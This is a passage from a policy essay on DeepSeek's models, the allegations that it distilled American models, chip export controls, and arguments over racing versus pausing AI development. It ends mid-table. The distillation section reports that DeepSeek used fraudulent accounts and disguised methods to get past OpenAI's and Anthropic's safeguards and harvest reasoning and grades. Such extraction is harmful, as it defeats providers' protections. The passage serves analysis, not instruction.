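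But DeepSeek was already working in the same direction. Its researchers published GRPO, the algorithm they later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. They released a preview of R1 only ten weeks after o1, so they had probably started work on it before OpenAI's announcement. It is unclear how long DeepSeek would have taken to put its full effort into the method if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. If it would have taken a few months, o1 made little difference to the gap, but if it would have taken two years, R1 depended heavily on o1 even though it contained none of OpenAI's code or data.

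DeepSeek wrote its own training framework, but the framework relies on PyTorch, a free programming library that Meta's researchers created. DeepSeek built two of the six smaller models it released with R1 from Meta's Llama, and the other four from Alibaba's Qwen.

### What DeepSeek added and who used it

DeepSeek's original contributions were mostly ways of getting more out of each chip. Its researchers had introduced multi-head latent attention with V2 earlier in 2024. They had also divided the experts more finely than Google had. V3 added the new routing method and DualPipe. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model, and it probably was, at least in published work.

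R1's contribution was a published recipe for a kind of model whose making OpenAI had kept secret.

Other developers quickly used V3 and R1. Huawei's Pangu model closely resembles V3, and Moonshot followed V3's design in Kimi K2. In the United States, Nvidia used answers from R1 to train its Llama Nemotron reasoning models, and the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. These American uses were also distillation or close to it, but DeepSeek's licence allowed them.

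It is harder to tell what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took from DeepSeek, because they do not publish their designs. They can learn a useful idea from DeepSeek's papers within days, while DeepSeek learns about theirs through products, published fragments and rumour. This helps the American companies stay ahead, and a paused American laboratory could keep learning from Chinese publications for as long as Chinese companies kept publishing.

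### The distillation dispute in 2025

The most serious claim about DeepSeek's dependence is that it trained on the outputs of American models without permission. In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI did not publish the evidence. Press reports at the time said that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen large amounts of data being withdrawn in late 2024 by accounts they suspected were linked to DeepSeek.

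Users noticed that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Deliberate distillation would explain this, but so would the ChatGPT answers that DeepSeek acknowledges were in the web text it trained on.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models unlawfully. It relied mainly on OpenAI, which told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. This account was much more specific than the January statement. But the committee published it without the underlying records, and OpenAI, as a competitor, had a commercial interest in the finding.

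In exchanges with the referees of the September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The dates partly support this. V3's pretraining text ends in July 2024, two months before o1's release, so it cannot contain o1's reasoning. But it could contain answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the July cutoff does not apply to the later fine-tuning data. The denial also does not address the charge that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading and filtering.

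Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other teams' replications showed the recipe was probably good enough to work without those outputs. The strongest evidence for this view is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any fine-tuning on worked solutions. Distillation therefore looks unnecessary for R1's central result, though not for the finished product.

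American officials have since treated the matter as settled. In written testimony to the committee in April 2026, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and said DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve the model. Using external data is not the same as training on OpenAI's answers, and DeepSeek's papers acknowledge only that the web text probably contained some of those answers.

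### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected new, disguised methods of getting past its defences and believed DeepSeek was using the results to train its next model. FDD, a Washington think tank, notes in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI released the memo publicly. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reported that OpenAI had still not given a detailed explanation.

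In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of these, less than 1%, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It said DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning, grade answers for reinforcement learning, and draft replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors.

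The White House took up the issue on 23 April. A memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American systems. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, said these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

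On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies dated DeepSeek's distillation campaigns to late 2024 and listed Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok as the targets. The agencies described distillation as the core of how the six companies build models, and wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excluded the cost of data it had acquired this way. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

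Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times the February total. It attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot from May to July. It also alleged that DeepSeek had silently passed some customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as its own, and saved exchanges for training. If so, a customer testing DeepSeek through certain coding tools may have been testing Claude. This would not affect CAISI's results for V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the weights itself.

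| Date | Accuser | Stated scale | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | None | A statement that it was reviewing evidence |
| April 2025 | House Select Committee | None | OpenAI's account of what DeepSeek employees did |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | None | A memo alleging new evasion methods, with few details |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek: over 150,000 exchanges | Totals, what the requests sought, and the kinds of records used to identify the companies |
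| September 2026 | NSA, FBI and CISA | Campaigns since late 2024 | Methods, and the models each company targeted |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek: over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days | Totals and descriptions of each campaign |

Nobody outside the accusing companies and agencies can check the underlying logs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims as "groundless and legally unsound", and the six companies did not respond to The Next Web. Still, the accusations have become more specific, and several companies and agencies describe similar conduct. DeepSeek was very likely collecting outputs from American models by 2026. The public case that it did so for V3 and R1 is weaker, because it relies on OpenAI's unpublished records and a starting date of late 2024.

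The dispute has continued. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on outputs of OpenAI's flagship after Anthropic tightened its defences.

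### How much the copied outputs could explain

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much distillation helped. One exchange might be a long worked solution, a grade for another model's answer, or a customer's request that DeepSeek passed along. The counts also cover different periods and depend on what Anthropic has detected. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for April to June at 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Three months later, Anthropic's figure for May to July was five times higher. Alibaba may have increased its traffic in July, or Anthropic may have found accounts it had missed.

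Even 150,000 good examples would be a substantial share of the roughly 800,000 that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though outsiders have only its word for this. It concludes that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but as EconoTimes points out, the disclosures do not measure how large that part is.

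The agencies are right that the $5.6 million leaves out any copied data, but buying that data would have added little. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would have cost $240,000, about 4% of V3's stated training cost. Distillation would mainly have saved DeepSeek the research needed to build a model that could give those answers. It can't easily explain why V3 needed so few chip-hours, since nearly all of them went into pretraining. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the story of R1's efficiency looks considerably more complicated a year later, which is fair for the finished R1 but less so for V3's chip-hours.

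### What a follower does during a pause

To see why this matters for a slowdown, suppose Chinese developers are 8 months behind, and American developers stop advancing for 6 months and then resume at their old speed. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

A follower that can advance at full speed on its own keeps going while the Americans pause. It gains 6 months, leaving it 2 months behind, and the gap stays the same after the Americans resume.

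A follower that can only copy needs 8 months to reproduce whatever the leader has shown. If the leader pauses for 6 months, the follower keeps copying the leader's last 8 months of work and ends the pause 2 months behind. It stays 2 months behind for 2 more months while it finishes copying that work. It then has nothing new to copy until the leader's first results after the pause are 8 months old, so its lag grows by a month every month until it is back to 8 months.

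With a 12-month pause, the two cases diverge sooner. The independent follower and the copier both catch up after 8 months, but the copier then stops advancing, while the independent follower is 4 months ahead by the end of the pause.

| | Follower with its own full speed | Follower that can only copy |
|---|---|---|
| End of a 6-month pause | 2 months behind | 2 months behind |
| 8 months after that pause ends | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
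| End of a 12-month pause | 4 months ahead | Level |
| 8 months after that pause ends | 4 months ahead | 8 months behind |

In the formula, the copier's f is zero while it still has something to copy and one once it has nothing left to copy. A single average value doesn't show this change. Neither kind of follower passes the leader during a pause shorter than the lag. Dependence determines whether the lead comes back after the pause, and who is ahead after a pause longer than the lag.

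DeepSeek's work falls between copying and independent development. Its choice of goals looks more like copying, since R1 followed o1. So does the steady gap between American and Chinese models. American laboratories have perhaps ten times the compute, so the gap would probably widen if both sides were advancing independently. A fixed delay in copying would keep it constant, which is roughly what the tests have found. But steady Chinese gains in efficiency or hardware could produce the same pattern by coincidence.

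DeepSeek, however, designed V3 and published GRPO before o1 came out, so it would not stop working when it ran out of American examples. China also has many AI researchers. EconoTimes cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that 41% of its 2025 sample worked in China and 34% in the United States. A follower like DeepSeek would probably catch up and then continue more slowly. If it kept half its speed once it had nothing left to copy, it would be 2 months ahead at the end of the 12-month pause, compared with 4 months for the fully independent follower.

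The evidence therefore favours the copying case for the pace Chinese laboratories have kept so far, and an intermediate case for what they would do in a long pause. If the United States alone paused for much longer than China's lag, the argument that American restraint helps China would still hold, but in a weaker form. For a pause of a few months, the argument mostly fails unless temporarily narrowing the lead is itself dangerous.

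Chinese developers could become more independent by obtaining more chips, testing more of their own ideas, or using AI to do the research. CNAS notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped to train itself. If copied models become good enough to find the next improvement, a developer that caught up with a paused leader by copying would no longer stall there. MiniMax's claim does not show that copied models can do this yet.

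Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a test of how much Chinese models rely on Claude's outputs. In October Anthropic said early results showed a 90% to 99% cut in the data distillers could harvest, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese models fall further behind over the following year, that would suggest they relied on the outputs heavily. If the gap does not widen, they either needed the outputs less than Anthropic believes or found another source. The allegations about GPT-6 Astra, if true, suggest they found another source, which would make the test much harder to interpret.

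### How fast following cuts both ways

Fast following weakens the case for racing because a leader cannot keep what it gains for long. If copying takes 8 months, Chinese laboratories match each American advance 8 months later, however fast American laboratories move. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, an 8-month lead is about 9 points. If American developers doubled their speed, the lead would grow to about 19 points, but Chinese models would also improve twice as fast, since their developers would have twice as much to copy each month. Anyone who fears what Chinese developers might do with a very capable model would therefore face that risk sooner.

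The same delay makes a pause less harmful to the leader. The leader gives up part of its lead and recovers it after resuming, and a pure copier cannot reach an ability before the leader does. Connor Leahy, a restraint advocate, has drawn on fast following in this way. But in the illustration, the 6-month pause keeps the lead below 8 months for 14 months, counting from the start of the pause. A race advocate who believes that a decisive threshold is close can reasonably object to that, especially if the follower can make some progress on its own.

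Race advocates can also reply that the United States should stop the copying. Kratsios has defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation while condemning covert campaigns to take American technology, a distinction that Axios thinks could become the basis for action against Chinese companies. If such measures lengthened the copying delay from 8 months to 12, a lead would last longer and there would be more to gain from racing. But the same measures would also let the United States pause for up to 12 months before even an independent follower caught up.

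## What DeepSeek showed about chip export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, so DeepSeek built V3 and R1 while American officials were trying to slow Chinese AI. If the controls limit China, the American lead depends on more than how fast American laboratories work, and the United States has more room for caution. The Commerce Department changed the controls several times on known dates, which makes them something like a natural experiment. But no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so the evidence about their effect is indirect.

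### Which rules covered DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, made its first large chip purchase before any of the export controls existed. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them major technology firms.

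The rule of 7 October 2022 set one threshold for a chip's processing power and another for the speed of its links to other chips. Officials expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that exceeded one threshold but not the other. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny fuses that it can blow after manufacture to work around defects. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering and kept the processing power of the H100.

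American officials recognised the mistake by the end of 2022, but the Commerce Department did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion that year, though not all of that was for AI chips. Amodei thinks DeepSeek's H800s probably arrived before the ban.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. Its memory is fast, so it is better at running models than at training them. Nvidia could legally sell it to China when R1 came out. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again.

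| Chip | Status under American rules | DeepSeek's known or reported use |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Legal until October 2022 | Preparatory experiments for R1 |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | Training V3 and R1 |
| H20 | Legal when R1 came out | Most of the fleet, by Patel and colleagues' estimate |
| H100 | Never legal | About 10,000 by the same estimate, which Nvidia's statement contradicts |
| Blackwell (the generation after the H100) | Never legal | Probably training V4 |

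The rules loosened in 2025. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips that the Biden administration had announced in January. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. Under a January 2026 rule, the department reviews such sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule also caps shipments at half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

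The department approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Many did not arrive, because Beijing restricted imports to push its companies towards domestic chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explanation.

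### Did the controls fail, or had they not yet taken effect?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Engineers who cannot get more chips have to use the ones they have more efficiently, while American companies with plenty of computing power feel less pressure to do so. If China later learns to make leading chips itself, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. Brookings also pointed to a black market in restricted chips and to Chinese companies' ability to use chips in other countries remotely. It concluded that the United States should try to stay ahead through investment and light regulation rather than by holding China back.

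RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) and CSIS reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Export controls take time to work, because companies keep the chips they already have. DeepSeek had its A100s before the first rule and trained V3 on chips that a badly drafted rule had let through. V3 is therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese company would fare under the stricter limits of October 2023. RAND thinks that if the department had closed the gap promptly, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which would have been much harder.

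Both also dispute that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. American laboratories pursue efficiency too, since any saving lets them train a better model for the same money. RAND adds that if less compute produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. CSIS notes that Nvidia could sell every advanced chip it could get manufactured, so each one kept out of China went to another customer, usually an American one.

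DeepSeek's engineering offers some support to each side. The H800's slow links probably prompted DualPipe and the four-node limit, but those methods mainly made up for the chip's limitations. Mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic save compute on any chip, and American companies were already using both. Compared with Anthropic's training costs, V3's was on the existing trend or modestly ahead of it. If scarcity had greatly improved efficiency, V3 should have been further ahead.

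Liang's remarks support the view that the shortage hurt. In July 2024, before DeepSeek was famous, he said the company's problem was chip bans, not money. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same result. CSIS takes that as the effect of using H800s instead of H100s, but the V3 report suggests a smaller effect, at least for that run. Liang may have had reason to overstate the handicap, since it makes his company's achievements look more impressive, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped him.

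DeepSeek also had outages after releasing R1 and stopped accepting sign-ups. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing capacity is far more likely. A company can train a good model on 2,048 chips and still be unable to run it for millions of people.

### Amodei's case that the controls were aimed at millions of chips

Amodei made the most specific defence of the controls. He wrote that officials never designed them to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, which is all that DeepSeek had. His concern was AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which he expected to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have that many chips. If China did too, both countries would have such AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money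 into military uses. If China did not, the United States and its allies would lead, perhaps for long enough to make that lead last.

He did not think smuggling could make up the difference. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He saw DeepSeek's reported mixture of chips as evidence that the controls were working, since a company with free access would have bought only H100s.

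Amodei, like Ball, thought R1 had matched o1 quickly because reasoning models were new and early gains required little spending. He expected such fast catch-up to end as spending rose, and predicted that the gap in chips would grow greatly with the next generation of clusters.

This argument makes DeepSeek's success compatible with effective controls, but it makes the controls hard to test until someone trains a model on millions of chips. Its nearer-term prediction, that reasoning models would quickly become too expensive for Chinese developers, is easier to check. China's lag has not clearly grown since R1, so that prediction did not come true. Chips may matter less than Amodei thought, Chinese companies may have found more of them, or copying American models may have made up for the shortage.

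### The chips behind V4

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Blackwell chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but the administration published no evidence. The official expected the company to remove technical traces of the chips and say it had used Huawei hardware, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek Shuts Out Nvidia from V4 Model, Gives Huawei Weeks-Long Head Start* (2026).

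Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from November, presents evidence that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found in the published weights of Chinese companies' models. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished weights. The software that generates the numbers arranges them according to how many processing cores the chip has. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800, have 132 cores, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

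DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and layout for ones that reproduced the traces. In a search that large, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest Blackwell matches for six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

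V3 matched Hopper chips, which fits DeepSeek's account but does not rule out smuggled H100s, because the method cannot distinguish them from H800s. V4-Flash matched one kind of Blackwell system and V4-Pro another. These matches only show which chips created the starting weights, but a developer would have little reason to start a model on one type of chip and train it on a weaker one. The analysis does not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

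Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048. At roughly $70,000 per Blackwell, the V4-Pro cluster would cost $140 million to $175 million, well within the amount of trade that Amodei thought a country could hide.

The controls therefore did not keep DeepSeek from using a few thousand of the best chips, which were enough for a model that CAISI placed eight months behind the frontier. This fits Amodei's claim that the controls can stop only much larger numbers of chips, but it undercuts the expectation that they would keep Chinese models more than a year behind.

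The shift to Blackwell was also recent and incomplete. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi still matched Hopper chips. Some of China's strongest labs were apparently using older hardware in 2026, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on UK AISI's short hacking tasks.

### Huawei as a substitute

If Huawei could supply enough good chips, American controls would matter much less. DeepSeek reportedly found that Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running models, and that Ascend chips were unattractive for training. Industry sources told CSIS that DeepSeek also thought Huawei's software would take years to become a workable alternative to Nvidia's.

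Huawei got much of its early supply by evading the controls. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had unknowingly made more than 2 million dies for shell companies acting for Huawei. That is enough for a million 910C chips, about three quarters of which would work after assembly. Each 910C has 60% of an H100's performance when running models, so the 750,000 working chips would equal about 450,000 H100s, more than twice the size of the world's largest AI cluster in early 2025.

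Once that stock runs out, Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. In early 2025 SMIC could process about 20,000 wafers a month at the required level, and about 16 of the 80 dies on each wafer worked fully. If every wafer had gone to Ascend chips, SMIC could have supplied enough dies for about 120,000 finished 910Cs a month. The real number was lower because SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors. Each 910C also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States barred from sale to China in December 2024. The plan had leaked months earlier, and Huawei stockpiled at least a year's supply. These figures are old, and Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was aiming for more than 70% self-sufficiency across China's chip industry by 2028.

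Chinese developers have moved towards Huawei chips faster for running models than for training them. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reports that DeepSeek let Chinese chipmakers, but not American ones, test V4 before its release. DeepSeek launched V4 on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* argues that Huawei does not need to match Nvidia chip for chip if DeepSeek makes its models light enough to run on the chips China has.

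Nvidia still dominates training. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site in May 2026. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was the only notable laboratory it found that disclosed training on Huawei's chips, though developers often disclose nothing, so there may be others. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia traces in it. But if DeepSeek, which has worked closely with Huawei, still used Blackwells to train V4, Huawei's chips were probably not yet a good substitute for training.

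### Smuggled and rented chips

The 2023 ban on the H800 created a smuggling business. While the H800 was legal, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle H100s, and there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling from that period. By early 2024, large-scale smuggling was well under way. Journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, and each network showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers fooled inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces chip export controls, had fewer than 600 employees.

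Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that trade figures were consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips reaching China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. That amount, for one route over 15 months, is three times what Amodei said could be hidden, though still well below $10 billion.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. The 2023 rule barred chip exports to other countries for companies based in China, but it did not clearly cover foreign data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers. Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours grew quickly as a result. The Bureau now argues that such rentals were illegal all along, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave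 America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power by October 2026.

In November 2026 the Bureau moved to close this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 or H800 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 chips. V3's cluster was almost three times that size, but the 512 chips used to turn V3 into R1 would have fallen under the limit. Existing providers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or drop those customers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping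 AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

Losing all rented capacity would cut China's compute by about a quarter. If a tenfold difference in compute equals one to two years of progress, as Astral Codex Ten assumes, the loss would set China back by roughly one and a half to three months. This rough estimate assumes that China would not replace the lost capacity with smuggled chips, Huawei chips or the H200s in Hong Kong.

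### What the chip gap means for restraint

These cases suggest that the controls raised China's costs and limited its companies' computing power, but did not stop its best laboratories from training strong models. American companies still have roughly ten times as much compute as Chinese companies. It is uncertain how much of that gap the controls caused, because American companies also have more money to spend, and in 2026 Beijing kept out chips that Washington had approved.

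The compute gap allows some American caution. Once a Chinese laboratory catches up with a paused American one, it must do its own research, which requires chips for experiments. In the earlier illustration of a 12-month pause, halving the speed of that research cut China's final lead from 4 months to 2. A chip shortage makes the slower case more likely. The shortage makes little difference during a pause of a few months, while Chinese developers still have American work to copy.

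The gap in computing power would still matter if the two countries' models became equally good. A country with ten times the computing power can run about ten times as many copies of a model, or let each copy work longer on a problem. An American pause in training would not remove that advantage as long as companies could keep running their existing models.

Both advantages depend on the controls lasting through the pause. If Huawei's chips became good enough for training, or if smuggling and rental grew to hundreds of thousands of chips, Chinese laboratories could work at closer to full speed, which would strengthen the argument that restraint helps China. Licensed sales could have the same effect sooner. The Commerce Department approved nearly 900,000 chips in six months, much closer to the millions Amodei referred to than any number smugglers are known to have moved. A pause that reduced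 American demand for chips would also give Nvidia a stronger reason to seek Chinese buyers. Restraint advocates who count on the American lead in compute have good reason to want strict export controls for as long as a pause lasts.

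## How the episode was used to argue for racing

Most of the evidence about DeepSeek's chips, costs and borrowing came out months after R1, but American politicians and executives drew their conclusions within a week. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell sharply, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that R1 showed the race "will be very competitive" and that Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO". He was referring to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main policy on AI safety, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He added, "Obviously not." Fox Business reported the post in *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*.

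Trump spoke to House Republicans in Florida that evening. He said DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", and that revoking Biden's rules would let companies focus on being the best instead of "the most woke". According to The Daily Wire's *'Should Be A Wake-Up Call'*, he called a cheaper way to build AI "a positive" because American companies could use it too, though he cautioned that nobody really knew whether DeepSeek's claims were true. When a reporter asked him in February whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project (2025)). He was right that Americans could use DeepSeek's work, as Nvidia and Perplexity soon did with R1, but that has no bearing on safety rules.

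In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks said the United States had "somewhere between a three and six month lead", which is at the short end of what later tests found. He gave two more reasons why the lead was so short: American companies had become complacent and wasted time on diversity programmes, and there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Within two days, Sacks had attributed the short lead to regulation, bad management and copying. If copying or complacency explains most of it, the Biden order explains little.

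Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, instead thought the United States should "out-innovate & race faster" and tighten chip controls. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that lawmakers and companies were asking for tighter chip controls and clearer federal standards on AI, and it thought DeepSeek called Trump's hands-off approach into question. So even in that first week, some people who wanted to beat China did not see R1 as a reason for less government.

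### What bound American laboratories before R1

Sacks's argument has four steps:

1. The Biden order slowed American laboratories.
2. China put no similar burden on its own.
3. The difference helped DeepSeek get close.
4. Removing the order would therefore protect the American lead.

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. R1 cannot have been the reason, because he was keeping a campaign promise, as the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* notes with approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) justified the revocation on the grounds that the order had hampered innovation "by imposing government control over AI development and deployment".

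The order did much less than that to the laboratories. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies to study AI, write guidance or change how they bought it. Developers' main duty was to report. A company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, how it protected the weights from theft, and how the model did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. The order did not require a company to get permission, pass any test or delay a release. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that rule when Trump revoked the order.

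Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of the reporting threshold. Its cluster was also about a thirtieth of the size that had to be reported. (Epoch AI's figures of 55 days at 23% of maximum speed imply a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.) An American company could have trained V3 in the same way without reporting anything. The released American models that DeepSeek was trying to match were also below the threshold. The largest of those with an estimate, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each reached 38% of it. The biggest laboratories presumably still had to report their plans for larger models, but a few lawyers and engineers could do that.

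California came closer to imposing a real constraint. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. If he had signed it, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, after DeepSeek released V3.

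Newsom objected in part that a rule covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. R1 is decent evidence for this, because it came close to o1 even though its base model fell far below either rule's threshold. This is a problem for anyone who bases safety rules on compute, but it does not show that the rules held American companies back.

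### The rules DeepSeek worked under

Sacks's version of the second step, that China imposed nothing similar, is wrong. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reported the claim but noted that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

The most important of these, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. These companies must use lawfully obtained training data, and their services must uphold "core socialist values". Companies whose services could influence public opinion, a category regulators interpret broadly enough to include chatbots, must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. To prepare, under a technical standard from February 2024,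 they need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90% of a sample of them acceptably.

| Rule | Status when R1 came out | Whom it covered | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
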